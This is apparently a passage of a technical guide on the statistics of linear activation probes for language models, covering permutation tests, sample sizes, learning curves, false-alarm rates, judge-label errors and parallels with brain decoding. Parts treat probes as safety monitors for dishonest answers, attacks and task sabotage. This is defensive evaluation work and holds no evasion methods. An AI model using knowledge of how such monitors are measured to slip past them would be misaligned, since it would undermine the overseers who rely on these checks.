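Each activation vector has 8,192 entries, as in the invented example. Jalal-Kamali used logistic regression with an L2 penalty and five folds that each kept the overall class proportions, and chose the penalty strength by an inner cross-validation. Jalal-Kamali tested every fourth layer, 20 in all, and for each layer reran the entire procedure on 200 random shuffles of the labels.

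Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. From layer 36 to layer 76 it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, peaking at 0.866. Every layer from 4 onwards scored above its shuffled runs at the usual threshold, and every layer from 16 onwards scored above all 200 of them. Layer 0 missed the threshold, even though a simple binomial calculation would give its 0.63 a p-value of about 0.005. This suggests that the shuffled scores vary more than the binomial formula predicts, which is the reason for running the shuffles.

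The study reports no correction for testing 20 layers, and with only 200 shuffles no layer could have passed a Bonferroni correction. The omission hardly matters here, because the peak is about seven binomial standard errors above 0.5, far more than the best of 20 layers could plausibly reach by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the layers declared significant, would also accept all 16 layers from layer 16 onwards, with a corrected p-value of about 0.006. The maximum-score correction needs no new runs if the same shuffled labels were used at every layer.

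The 0.866 is probably slightly too high, because it is the best of several similar scores. If the 11 layers on the plateau are equally good, their range of about 4 points suggests that choosing the best one added roughly 2 points, so 0.85 would be a fairer figure. The study gives no interval for the 0.866. Treating the 100 results as independent tests gives a margin of about 7 points either way, and the true uncertainty is likely larger.

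To see how much a probe can learn from the prompt alone, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had not written any of the responses. That probe reached 0.72. A model's activations can show that a request is ambiguous even if the model isn't about to ask a question, so well over half of the margin above chance for the larger model's probe may come from the ambiguity of the requests.

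The remaining gap of about 14 points is probably not due to chance. If the two probes made their mistakes independently, exactly one of them would be right on about 34 prompts, the better probe on about 24 and the other on about 10, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.024. Probes tested on the same prompts usually share some mistakes, which would make the evidence stronger. The gap may arise because the larger model's activations contain information about its own upcoming response, or simply because the larger model interprets ambiguous prompts better. Jalal-Kamali concedes that the second explanation could account for part of the gap.

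The study also reports that two halves of the data give nearly the same direction. At layer 40, the difference between the class means computed from 50 prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the one computed from the other 50 (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular). The probe that scored 0.866 used a different direction, found by logistic regression. Jalal-Kamali also fitted another penalised direction, using ridge regression, and its similarity across halves was only 0.29. Both methods separated the classes about equally well on held-out prompts, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.96 for the difference of means and 0.96 and 0.91 for ridge. With so many more inputs than examples, very different directions can work equally well, so a good score is weak evidence that a researcher has found a unique direction.

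Even the 0.82 lacks a proper comparison. A random direction had a similarity of 0.01 across the halves, but random directions in 8,192 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Differences between class means can line up more closely by chance. If the activations vary mostly along ten or so directions, two differences computed from shuffled labels would have similarities scattered around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 0.3. A similarity of 0.82 would still be unusual, but much less so than the comparison with 0.01 implies. Shuffling the labels within each half and recomputing the similarity a few hundred times would show how unusual it is, and would take only seconds.

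Changing the activations gives the most direct evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour. Jalal-Kamali added the layer-40 direction to the activations while the model answered 50 held-out prompts. The share of clarifying responses was 40% without any push, 0% with the strongest push away from that behaviour and 86% with the strongest push towards it. Removing the direction at all layers cut the number of clarifying responses from 21 to 9 in one half of the prompts and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction changed it by at most 2. These results suggest that the difference-of-means direction affects whether the model gives a clarifying response, but they don't validate the logistic probe's accuracy.

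The study has no text-feature or random-weight baseline, so we don't know how much of the 0.72 a simple word count would have achieved. It also doesn't report whether any of the 100 prompts are close variants of each other, which ordinary folds could have split between the training and test sets.

The study already has the data for a more informative control. Claude Opus 4.7, another of the six models it tested, gave responses in the clarifying category on 60 of the same 100 prompts, so the two models must have behaved differently on at least 18. If the probe mainly detects ambiguity, it should predict Opus's responses on those 18 or more prompts about as well as Llama's, but if it detects what Llama is about to do, its predictions should match only Llama's.

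## How many examples a probe needs

The clarifying-question study and the invented example both use 100 prompts. Whether that is enough depends on whether the prompts are for training or testing, because training a good probe and measuring its accuracy can take very different numbers of examples. In *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2012) trained classifiers to recognise blood and tumour cells from the light the cells scatter. With about 20 training cells per class, a classifier recognised 90% of white blood cells, but measuring that rate to within about 5 percentage points either way requires testing about 140 white blood cells.

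### Training size and accuracy for a difference-of-means probe

The difference-of-means probe is simple enough that we can calculate its accuracy in advance. Suppose we have $n$ training examples per class, the two class means are a distance $\delta$ apart, and each activation is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise of variance one in each of $d$ directions.

If she knew the exact means, $w$ would have length $\delta$. A new positive example would score $\delta^2/2$ above the threshold on average, with a standard deviation of $\delta$. The probe would be right with probability $\Phi(\delta/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For $\delta = 3$ this is 93.3%, and no classifier can do better on such data.

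She only has estimates, though. Each estimated mean has an error of variance $1/n$ in every direction, so $w$ has an error of variance $2/n$ in every direction. These errors don't move the average score of a new example much, because they are as likely to point one way as the other. But together they add about $2d/n$ to the squared length of $w$, and a longer $w$ picks up more of the new example's own noise. The standard deviation of the score rises from $\delta$ to $\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2d/n}$, which gives

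$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2/2}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2d/n}}\right).$$

This ignores a small error in the threshold. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved a more general result for large $d$, which reduces to this formula when the classes are the same size. With $\delta = 3$ it gives:

| Training examples per class | 4,096 directions | 100 directions |
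|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63% | 89% |
| 500 | 81% | 93% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 93% |

The error term $2d/n$ equals the signal term $\delta^2$ when $n = 2d/\delta^2$, which is about 910 examples per class for 4,096 directions. Halving the distance between the means quadruples this number.

The right-hand column matters because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If the noise along direction $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, both the error in $w$ and the new example's noise are proportional to $\lambda_i$ along that direction. The sum of the $\lambda_i^2$ then takes the place of $d$, in units where the noise along the class difference has variance one. Suppose 100 of the 4,096 directions have variance 1 and the other 3,996 have variance 0.1. The sum is 100 + 40, so the probe behaves as if it had only 140 directions. (If the class difference lies along an unusually quiet direction,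 the sum can also exceed 4,096. Logistic regression may then do much better, because it can give noisy directions less weight.)

### Ten examples per input

A common rule of thumb is to use ten examples per input, or 40,960 for activations with 4,096 entries. Under this rule, $2d/n$ is 0.4 whatever the number of inputs. With $\delta = 3$, the probe's accuracy is then 92.9%, which is 0.4 points below the maximum, but a quarter as many examples would give 92%. If the noise has only 100 effective directions, 100 examples, or one for every 41 inputs, give 89%.

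The rule gives too few examples when the signal is weak, because it is based on the number of inputs and not on how far apart the classes are. For $\delta = 1$, a probe trained on that many examples reaches 66% accuracy, when the maximum is 69%.

The rule makes more sense for regression without a penalty. With ten examples per input, the average squared error of least squares is about 11% above the noise variance, according to the formula given earlier. The error grows without limit as the number of examples falls towards the number of inputs, which does not happen with a penalised probe or a difference of means.

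Using fewer inputs can also reduce the number of examples a probe needs. Fan and Fan simulated 4,500 inputs, about 90 of which differed between the classes, with 30 training examples per class. A classifier that used all the inputs was wrong 25% of the time. When they kept only the inputs that best separated the training examples, and used those examples to choose how many to keep, the error rate fell to 1.5%. This worked because a few inputs carried most of the signal. If a truth direction is spread evenly over thousands of activation entries, dropping entries would remove signal along with noise.

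### Learning curves

The researcher doesn't know $\delta$ or the effective number of directions for a new property, but she can plot a learning curve, which shows how accuracy changes with the number of training examples. A flat curve suggests that more labels won't help. If the curve is still rising, she can extrapolate it to estimate how accurate the probe would be with more labels.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured such curves on 20 language models, using between 32 and a million labels. They built six new datasets because on many public ones, either a probe is close to its best score after 32 labels or the labels run out before the curve levels off. The new datasets consist of contrast pairs, such as one statement that names the army a man served in and another that replaces it with the Marine Corps.

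Write $E$ for the probe's error, defined as 1 − AUROC, and $D$ for the number of labels. For a probe that reads all layers and scores every token, Wu and Wei found that a simple curve fits reasonably well:

$$E = E_\infty + (0.5 - E_\infty)\,\frac{D_0}{D + D_0}.$$

The probe's error starts at 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, and falls towards a floor $E_\infty$. At $D = D_0$ it is halfway to that floor. On the truth dataset, a probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had an error of 0.18 after a million labels and needed 8,200 labels to get halfway. A probe on the largest, with 72 billion parameters, reached 0.056 and needed only 240.

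Under this formula, covering 90% of the distance takes $9D_0$ labels and covering 99% takes $99D_0$. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the first 90% therefore takes about 2,200 labels, and the next 9% takes about 22,000 more.

A researcher with few labels may also do better with a simpler probe. On the 32-billion-parameter model, a logistic regression on the last token of one layer had lower error than the probe that reads all layers until there were about 9,100 labels. Wu and Wei had predicted from the smaller models alone that the all-layer probe would overtake it at 9,300 labels.

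Their curves extrapolate fairly well from smaller models to larger ones. When fitted to at least three model sizes in a family, they predicted the error at the next size to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the last two sizes. A discrepancy of 0.02 in the prediction is small for a probe with an AUROC of 0.80, but for one at 0.95 it is 40% of the gap to a perfect score.

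Extrapolating a single short curve is much riskier. Wu and Wei looked at 45 cases where a team could reach a target error either by labelling more examples or by switching to a larger model. A curve fitted only to the current model's results correctly predicted the cheaper option in 40% of cases, while the laws fitted across several model sizes did so in 73%.

The invented example shows why. The difference-of-means probe scored 82% when trained on 80 prompts. The formula for its accuracy gives that figure under at least two very different assumptions:

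| Training prompts, both classes together | 40 | 80 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means 3 apart, 300 effective directions | 76% | 82% | 92% |
| Means 6.2 apart, 8,192 directions | 74% | 82% | 98% |

In the first case the probe can never exceed 93%, and in the second it approaches 100%. With 40 training prompts instead of 80, the two cases would differ by only 2 points, which is less than the standard error of a score from 100 test prompts.

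Beleites and colleagues saw this happen in simulations where they knew the true accuracy. They grew a dataset to 25 examples per class and estimated the accuracy at each size by five-fold cross-validation, repeated 100 times. For white blood cells, the true accuracy was unusually high with 4 to 10 training examples, but the estimate dipped twice in that range. For one kind of tumour cell, the estimate jumped up and down as they added cells one at a time. Repeating the cross-validation couldn't fix this, because every repetition tested on the same few cells.

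### Kinds of example

The number of training examples a probe needs also depends on how many kinds of example it has to handle. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained linear probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. Each probe had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Reaching half the eventual gain in AUROC took a median of 22 examples for each of the first two properties and 164 for the third.

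When Checkervarty trained and tested probes on a single kind of conversation, such as replies that refuse for no good reason, 7 to 11 examples gave half the gain for all three properties, so instruction-following was no harder to learn within one kind. However, training on other kinds helped it less. Probes trained without the kind used for testing still got 95% of the gain for high-stakes situations and 90% for harmful replies, but only about two-thirds for instruction-following.

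Checkervarty turns this into a rough planning rule. Write down the $K$ kinds of conversation the property covers, train a probe on one kind, and measure its AUROC, $T$, on the others. Then multiply the number of examples needed for one kind by

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T).$$

$R$ is 1 when probes transfer perfectly ($T = 1$) and $K$ when they don't transfer at all ($T = 0.5$), meaning every kind needs its own examples. For instruction-following, with six kinds and a $T$ of 0.80, the rule gives a multiplier of 3, but the measured one was about 5. The rule was within a factor of two of the measurement for 8 of 13 test sets with synthetic training data and 12 of 14 with real data, which is accurate enough to tell whether a probe needs dozens of examples or hundreds.

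The small training sizes exclude the 290 to 1,908 labelled real conversations that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training each probe, so even the probes trained on ten examples relied on hundreds more. The fitted sizes are also imprecise when a curve is still rising at 590 examples. For about a third of the curves, the upper end of the 95% interval for the half-gain size is more than ten times the lower end.

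Adding examples of the wrong kind can make a probe worse. When one language model wrote instruction-following examples without being given a description of the test conversations, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

### Test examples for a chosen margin

Planning a test set is easier, because the binomial formula gives the size directly. For a 95% interval of $\pm h$ around an expected accuracy $p$, the number of independent test examples is

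$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}.$$

At any accuracy, halving the margin of error quadruples the number of examples needed. At 90% accuracy, a margin of ±5 points requires about 138 examples and ±2 points requires about 864. At 75% accuracy, the same margins require about 288 and 1,801.

Beleites and colleagues recommend deciding first how wide an interval is acceptable. They consider 75 to 100 test cases the usual minimum for a good but imperfect classifier. With 90 correct out of 100, their interval runs from 83% to 94%, which for classifying white blood cells ranges from quite bad to really good. For an interval at most 10 points wide, they calculate that 141 cases are needed at 90% accuracy. This is close to the 138 above, and differs because they use a slightly different interval. At 89% accuracy the number rises to 153, so it is sensible to plan for a somewhat lower accuracy than one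 hopes for.

Each of these counts applies to one quantity. If the researcher wants the false-positive rate to within 2 points, only negative examples count. Related prompts count for less, according to their effective sample size. The formula also assumes a fixed probe and a separate test set. A cross-validated score is usually less precise, and Varoquaux's rule puts its error at ±10 points for 100 examples.

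### Test examples for comparing two probes

Comparing probes usually takes more data than measuring the performance of one. Beleites and colleagues give the example of an old classifier that recognised 75% of tumour cells in a test on 25 cells. If a new classifier truly recognises 90%, the chance of showing that it is better is at most 62%, even if it is tested on an unlimited number of cells, because the old result is so imprecise.

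Testing both probes on the same prompts helps a great deal. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in accuracy and $q$ the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two probes is right. For McNemar's test at the 5% level, 80% power takes about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q - \Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

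test prompts. In the invented comparison, logistic regression led the difference of means by 5 points and the two disagreed on 11 prompts out of 100. If those are the true rates, the researcher needs about 340 test prompts. If the probes disagreed on 45% of the prompts, the same 5-point lead would take about 1,400.

### A planning rule written for probes

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule for choosing the training set size when comparing two probes or two networks. The researcher measures the accuracy gap between the two on a small pilot dataset, then finds how many training examples guarantee that each probe is within half that gap of the best possible probe of its type. Validation and test sets need additional examples, and in the paper's experiments each was a quarter the size of the training set.

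The guarantee comes from a standard argument in learning theory. For one fixed classifier and $n$ examples, the probability that its accuracy on those examples differs from its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. Training picks the best-looking classifier out of a large set $\mathcal{F}$, so the argument adds up this probability over all $|\mathcal{F}|$ classifiers. If none of them is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$, the one chosen is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. To keep the total probability of failure below $p_0$, it is enough to have

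$$n = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{F}|}{p_0}.$$

Zhu and colleagues count the classifiers using the fact that a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, so each weight can take $2^{32}$ values. A probe on $D$ inputs has $D+1$ weights including the threshold, and they give the number of classifiers as $2^{32} \times (D+1)$. The correct count is $2^{32(D+1)}$, because any value of one weight can be combined with any values of the others. In the same way, a lock with three dials of ten digits has 10 × 10 × 10 settings.

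For 4,096 inputs, a margin of 5 points and a failure probability of $10^{-8}$, correcting the error in the count raises the logarithm from about 50 to about 91,000. The 40,000 training examples that Zhu and colleagues state become about 73 million. The corrected bound is true, but it is far too pessimistic for planning because it has to hold for every possible dataset and every setting of the weights.

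Their experiments couldn't reveal the mistake because they checked only whether the recommended number of examples was enough, and a large overestimate always passes that check. One experiment compared BERT with GloVe, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector, on telling past from present tense. Depending on the pilot, the recommendation ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million training examples. That is about ten to 280 times as many as needed, since 16,384 training examples and 4,096 test examples already gave enough power.

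The power simulations don't depend on the bound and remain useful. Zhu and colleagues drew repeated samples from the test results and counted how often McNemar's test was significant. The table shows the test set sizes that gave a power of at least 0.8.

| Comparison | Test examples |
|---|---|
| BERT against BERT further trained on scrambled text | 256 |
| GloVe against GloVe with noise of variance 0.1 | 1,024 |
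| BERT against GloVe, detecting tense | 4,096 |
| GloVe against GloVe with noise of variance 0.03 | up to 16,384 |
| Logistic regression against a small neural network, detecting swapped words | more than 16,384 |

These figures are rough, because the sizes tested were a factor of four apart and the training sets grew along with the test sets. They are compatible with the formula for McNemar's test. The accuracy gap between the two versions of BERT was about 13 points, and if the probes disagreed on 35% of the prompts, the formula gives about 160 test prompts.

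A pilot study is still worth running to estimate how often the probes disagree, but its accuracy gap is a poor basis for planning. With 64 test prompts and 20% disagreement, the gap has a standard error of about 5.6 points. The researcher should instead plan around a difference she decides would matter, say 3 points.

### False alarms and rare attacks

A probe used as a monitor runs on so much traffic that its false-positive rate has to be very low, and measuring a very low rate takes many negative examples. Suppose a probe flags none of $n$ independent harmless prompts. If its true false-positive rate is $f$, the probability of seeing no false positives is $(1-f)^n$, or about $e^{-fn}$. That drops to 5% when $fn$ reaches 3, so with 95% confidence the rate is at most $3/n$, a bound known as the rule of three. If the probe flags none of 3,000 harmless prompts, the bound is 0.1%.

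One false alarm in 3,000 raises the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. The rule of three also gives a lower limit on the rate of correct detections when there are no misses. Beleites and colleagues calculate a lower limit of 95% for a classifier that gets 58 out of 58 right, and the rule gives 94.8% (100% minus 3/58).

The limit still holds if the researcher uses the same 3,000 prompts to set the threshold just above their highest score. The chance that more than a share $f$ of all harmless prompts score above that maximum is again $(1-f)^n$. But the probe must have been fixed beforehand. If she compares 80 layers on these prompts and keeps the one that best separates them from attacks, the limit no longer applies.

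A false-positive rate of 0.1% may still be too high when attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the probe catches 90% of them. In a million prompts, it catches 90 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 8% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. By the rule of three, supporting a rate that low takes about 33,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

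Attacks are harder to collect. To show that a probe misses at most 5% of them, the company needs about 60 attacks, all of which the probe catches. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the company would have to label about 600,000 prompts to find that many. It can write attacks instead, but the result then applies only to attacks like the ones it wrote.

### Training with one to ten positive examples

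In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied the case where a company has thousands of harmless examples and only a few of the behaviour it wants to catch. They trained 13 kinds of probe to detect spam in emails and dishonest answers to questions. For each number of positive examples, they compared a balanced training set with one that had many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

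The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the average results of the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives a probe detects at a 1% false positive rate. The text-message results come from probes trained on the emails.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
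| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Gains of this size are plausible. For a difference-of-means probe with $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives, the error term $2d/n$ becomes $d(1/n_1 + 1/n_0)$. Unlimited negatives remove only the second part, so they are worth at most as much as doubling both classes of a balanced set. The AUROC of such a probe is about

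$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2\,\big(\delta^2 + d(1/n_1 + 1/n_0)\big)}}\right).$$

With 140 effective directions, $\delta = 3$ and five positives, increasing the negatives from five to 1,750 raises the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.85. With 100 positives, increasing the negatives from 100 to 1,750 raises it only from 0.968 to 0.975.

However, a difference-of-means probe trained this way needs a new threshold. The average of five positives is so noisy that even a new positive tends to be closer to the well-measured negative average. With the numbers above, the usual threshold halfway between the averages would catch only about 6% of positives. AUROC doesn't show this problem. The company can fix it by setting the threshold from the scores of negatives held out of training.

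The results on text messages are less encouraging. With 1 to 10 positive examples, the AUROC rose slightly but recall fell, and with 50 to 150, both fell. Adding harmless emails may help a probe identify harmless emails but not harmless text messages.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam emails based on the real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 probes, tripling worked best. Ten or twenty times as many positives generally made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to detect the language model's style, and some of the generated emails were very similar. On text messages, three to five times as many positives tended to help.

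Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation set for these results, since a company with five positive examples can't spare any for validation. They fixed the penalty and other settings in advance, so tuning didn't inflate the scores. They took the layer for the spam probes from the earlier study of 113 datasets, where it was chosen using far more labels than such a company would have.

The tests are easier than real monitoring in two ways. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the language model classified correctly when asked, and only questions whose answer it knew. They also report averages over ten random draws of the training data, while a company would have only one draw, which could be unlucky.

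Measuring all this required plenty of labelled positives for testing. A company with only five could train a probe on them but would have none left to test it. If it kept all five for testing instead and the probe caught every one, the result would support only the claim that the probe's detection rate is at least 55%.

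## Where probing differs from brain decoding

Much of the advice so far comes from brain decoding, where measurements are noisy, slow to collect and different in every person. Activations are almost free of noise, new prompts are usually easy to collect, and a probe study often covers a single network. Some of these precautions are therefore unnecessary for probes, but other sources of error, such as the labels and the choice of network, matter more.

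### Repeating a prompt

If a person looks at the same photograph ten times, the scanner produces ten different readings. Suppose a voxel's response varies between photographs with variance $\tau^2$, and each reading adds independent noise with variance $\nu^2$. Averaging $r$ readings per photograph gives a variance across photographs of $\tau^2 + \nu^2/r$, so repeats make the differences between photographs easier to see.

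For a network, $\nu^2$ is practically zero, so running a prompt ten times gives ten copies of the same activation. The copies add no information and can end up in both the training and test sets, so running new prompts is more useful than repeating old ones.

Repeats do help when the label describes the model's own behaviour. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to a lie in one response and the truth in the next. The activation at the last prompt token is the same each time, so a probe on it makes the same prediction for every response. If half the prompts lead to a lie 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, no such probe can be right about more than 85% of the responses. Researchers can estimate this limit by sampling, say, 20 responses per prompt and counting how many are lies.

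### Rounding errors

Identical prompts don't always give exactly the same activations. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 is 1.00 if we add from left to right, but 1.01 if we add the two small numbers first. The order can depend on the batch size, the number of prompts the hardware processes together.

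This variation isn't random in the way scanner noise is. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that repeated runs agreed to the last bit when the batch size, number format, software, type of graphics card and division of the model among cards stayed the same. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, where the software added partial sums in whatever order they arrived.

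Batch size can vary once a monitor is deployed, so Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much such changes affect probes. Khatri trained 768 probes, some linear and some small neural networks, to detect sentiment or spam from the activations of three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe then classified the same test examples under other batch sizes and number formats.

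For probes on the last prompt token, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual predictions changed. When Khatri used 32-bit numbers and varied only the batch size, none of 201,960 predictions changed. Accuracy measured on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 1 point, so rounding is a minor source of error here.

Rounding matters more for probes applied to the model's response. Even if the model always picks the most probable token, a rounding error can swap two nearly equal candidates and change the text that follows. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, two runs with different batch sizes were producing different tokens for 25% of inputs by the 20th token. Khatri found that 12.9% of probe predictions changed where the tokens differed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where they matched, so the changes came mainly from differences in the text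 rather than instability in the probes.

Much of this doesn't show up in accuracy, because a prediction that changes from right to wrong cancels one that changes from wrong to right. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how many individual predictions change. Researchers comparing two probes on responses should save the activations, or save the text and rerun the model on exactly that text.

Labels can change too, if they depend on what the model writes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran language models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With bfloat16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations, or just under three problems. With 32-bit numbers it was zero. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard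 deviation with bfloat16 was about 1 point. The labels for a probe trained to predict whether the model's answer will be correct could therefore differ somewhat between servers.

### Labels from language-model judges

In a brain-decoding experiment, the researcher knows which picture she showed, but the labels in a probe study depend on a judgment about whether a response was deceptive or harmful. That judgment often comes from another language model, called a judge.

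Suppose the probe's true accuracy is $a$ and the judge mislabels a share $e$ of the test examples. If their mistakes are independent, the measured accuracy with two classes is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e,$$

because the probe also gets credit when both are wrong. A probe that is 90% accurate scores 82% against a judge that is wrong 10% of the time.

The judge's mistakes may not be independent of the probe's. If both mistake a polite tone for honesty, they agree on the wrong answer. If the probe is right on 80% of examples and the judge mislabels 10%, the measured accuracy could be anywhere from 70% (if the judge errs only where the probe is right) to 90% (if it errs only where the probe is wrong). A larger test set doesn't reduce this error, and cross-validation and confidence intervals don't account for it.

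Having several judges vote, as in Jalal-Kamali's study of clarifying questions, helps only with the mistakes they don't share. If five judges were each wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong in 0.9% of cases if their mistakes were independent, but in 10% if they always made the same ones.

The researcher can measure the problem by labelling a random sample of the test set by hand. Say the probe agrees with the judge on 88% of 2,000 test responses, and she labels 200 of them herself. On those 200, the probe agrees with the judge 177 times but with her only 165 times, a difference of 6 percentage points. Her corrected estimate of the probe's accuracy is 88 − 6, or 82%.

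Its standard error is about 2.3 points, compared with 2.7 if she used only her 200 labels, so this judge adds little precision. In this invented case, the judge disagreed with her on 20 of the 200 responses. If it disagreed with her on only 2% of responses, the standard error would fall to about 1.2 points.

Careful labels matter more in the test set than in the training set. If a judge mislabels 10% of both classes at random, the expected difference between the class means shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction. A difference-of-means probe then needs about 1.56 times as many training examples to reach the same accuracy. Systematic mistakes are worse because the probe learns to reproduce them.

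### Fresh test sets

Varoquaux calls a large independent test set the standard remedy for overfitting, but notes that it is hard to obtain in brain imaging because the data are expensive. People also tire in the scanner, which limits how much data one person can provide.

The test set has to be large for this to work. Varoquaux looked at a public contest to predict schizophrenia from brain scans of 144 people, with 86 for training and two test sets of 30 and 28. A method's scores on the two test sets commonly differed by up to 15 points in either direction. With so few people, chance alone could explain gaps of that size.

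A probe researcher can often write more test prompts in an afternoon. In the invented example, cross-validation on 100 prompts gave 87%, with an error of roughly 10 points either way, and provided little information about the sixth probe, which is the one she will use. If she tests that probe on 1,000 new, independent prompts and it again scores 87%, the 95% margin is 2.1 points and the score measures that probe directly. She doesn't need an outer loop or a correction for correlated folds, and it doesn't matter how many layers she tried beforehand.

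The new prompts should use new templates, because more prompts from the same ten templates would add little. If the researcher changes the probe after seeing its test score, she needs a new test set to evaluate it fairly. Unlike a brain researcher, she can simply write one.

Cross-validation remains useful when positive examples are rare or their labels require experts. The right choice depends on what is scarce:

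| Situation | Example | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and labels are both cheap | True and false statements about cities | A fresh test set of 1,000 or more prompts |
| Prompts are cheap but labels need people | Whether a reply is manipulative | A judge's labels on many replies, corrected with hand labels on a random part |
| The behaviour is rare | Sabotage of an assigned task | Grouped cross-validation on the positives, with a large separate set of negatives |
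| Every example is expensive | Conversations labelled by doctors | Nested, grouped cross-validation |

When a behaviour is rare, the detection rate stays uncertain no matter how many negatives there are. If a probe finds 16 of 20 independent positives, the Wilson interval is 58% to 92%, and cross-validation makes the true uncertainty somewhat larger.

### Drawing conclusions about a group of people

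Brain researchers usually want to know about people in general. Voxels don't line up exactly between brains, so researchers often train a separate classifier for each person and then use a t-test to check whether the average accuracy exceeds 50%.

Stelzer, Chen and Turner (2013), in *Statistical inference and multiple testing correction in classification-based multi-voxel pattern analysis (MVPA)*, argue that this t-test is inappropriate for maps of accuracy across the brain and propose a permutation test for the group. *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli*, a brain-imaging study, shows what a test of this kind involves:

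1. Shuffle the labels within each person's data and rerun the decoding, 25 times per person.
2. Pick one of the 25 shuffled results at random for each person, and average them over people.
3. Repeat step 2 10,000 times to see what group averages arise by chance.
4. Compare the real group average with these.

The t-test can go wrong because accuracies come in discrete steps and aren't normally distributed. *Statistical inference and multiple testing correction in MVPA* (Stelzer, 2015) reports 100 simulations without any signal, in which the significance threshold should have let through about five false clusters of voxels. The t-test method found 17, while the permutation method found one.

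*Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes, 2015) raises an objection that applies even if the p-value is correct. A person's true accuracy can't be below 50%, because a brain area can't contain negative information, although their measured accuracy can fall below 50% by chance. The average true accuracy is therefore above 50% if even one person's is, so a significant result shows only that some people have the effect, not that it is typical.

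Suppose the true decoding accuracy is 70% for 4 people out of 20 and 50% for the other 16, with 200 independent trials per person. The average is 54%, and the t-test would typically give a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, even though 16 of the 20 people have no effect. Allefeld and colleagues point out that the permutation test of Stelzer and colleagues has the same limitation, because its shuffles simulate the case where nobody has the effect.

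Their alternative estimates how common the effect is. Let $m$ be the lowest accuracy among $N$ people, and $p(m)$ the probability that a person without the effect scores at least $m$. People with the effect reach $m$ with a probability of at most one. If a share $\gamma$ of the population has the effect, the probability that all $N$ people score at least $m$ is therefore at most

$$\big[(1-\gamma)\,p(m) + \gamma\big]^N .$$

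The researcher can reject every $\gamma$ for which this is below 0.05. If a person without the effect would reach the lowest score among 20 people 31% of the time, she can conclude that at least 79% of the population has the effect. But a single low score can prevent the test from supporting any conclusion. This would probably happen in the example with 4 people out of 20, where the lowest score would be around 44%.

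### When one model is enough

A probe study of one language model is like a brain study of one person. One model is enough if the claim is only about that model. For example, a company that monitors its own model doesn't need to know whether the probe would work on another. One model is also enough to show that something is possible, such as that a language model can encode whether a statement is true in a form that a linear probe can read.

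A researcher needs several models to claim that a training method makes truth easier to decode, or that language models in general encode it. The objection of Allefeld and colleagues applies here too if she trains a separate probe for each model and reports only that the average accuracy beats 50%. But she can test each model on thousands of prompts, so she can usually tell which models have the effect and report them one by one. (For a probe tested on a different dataset, the true accuracy can fall below 50%, so the objection doesn't apply to average transfer scores.)

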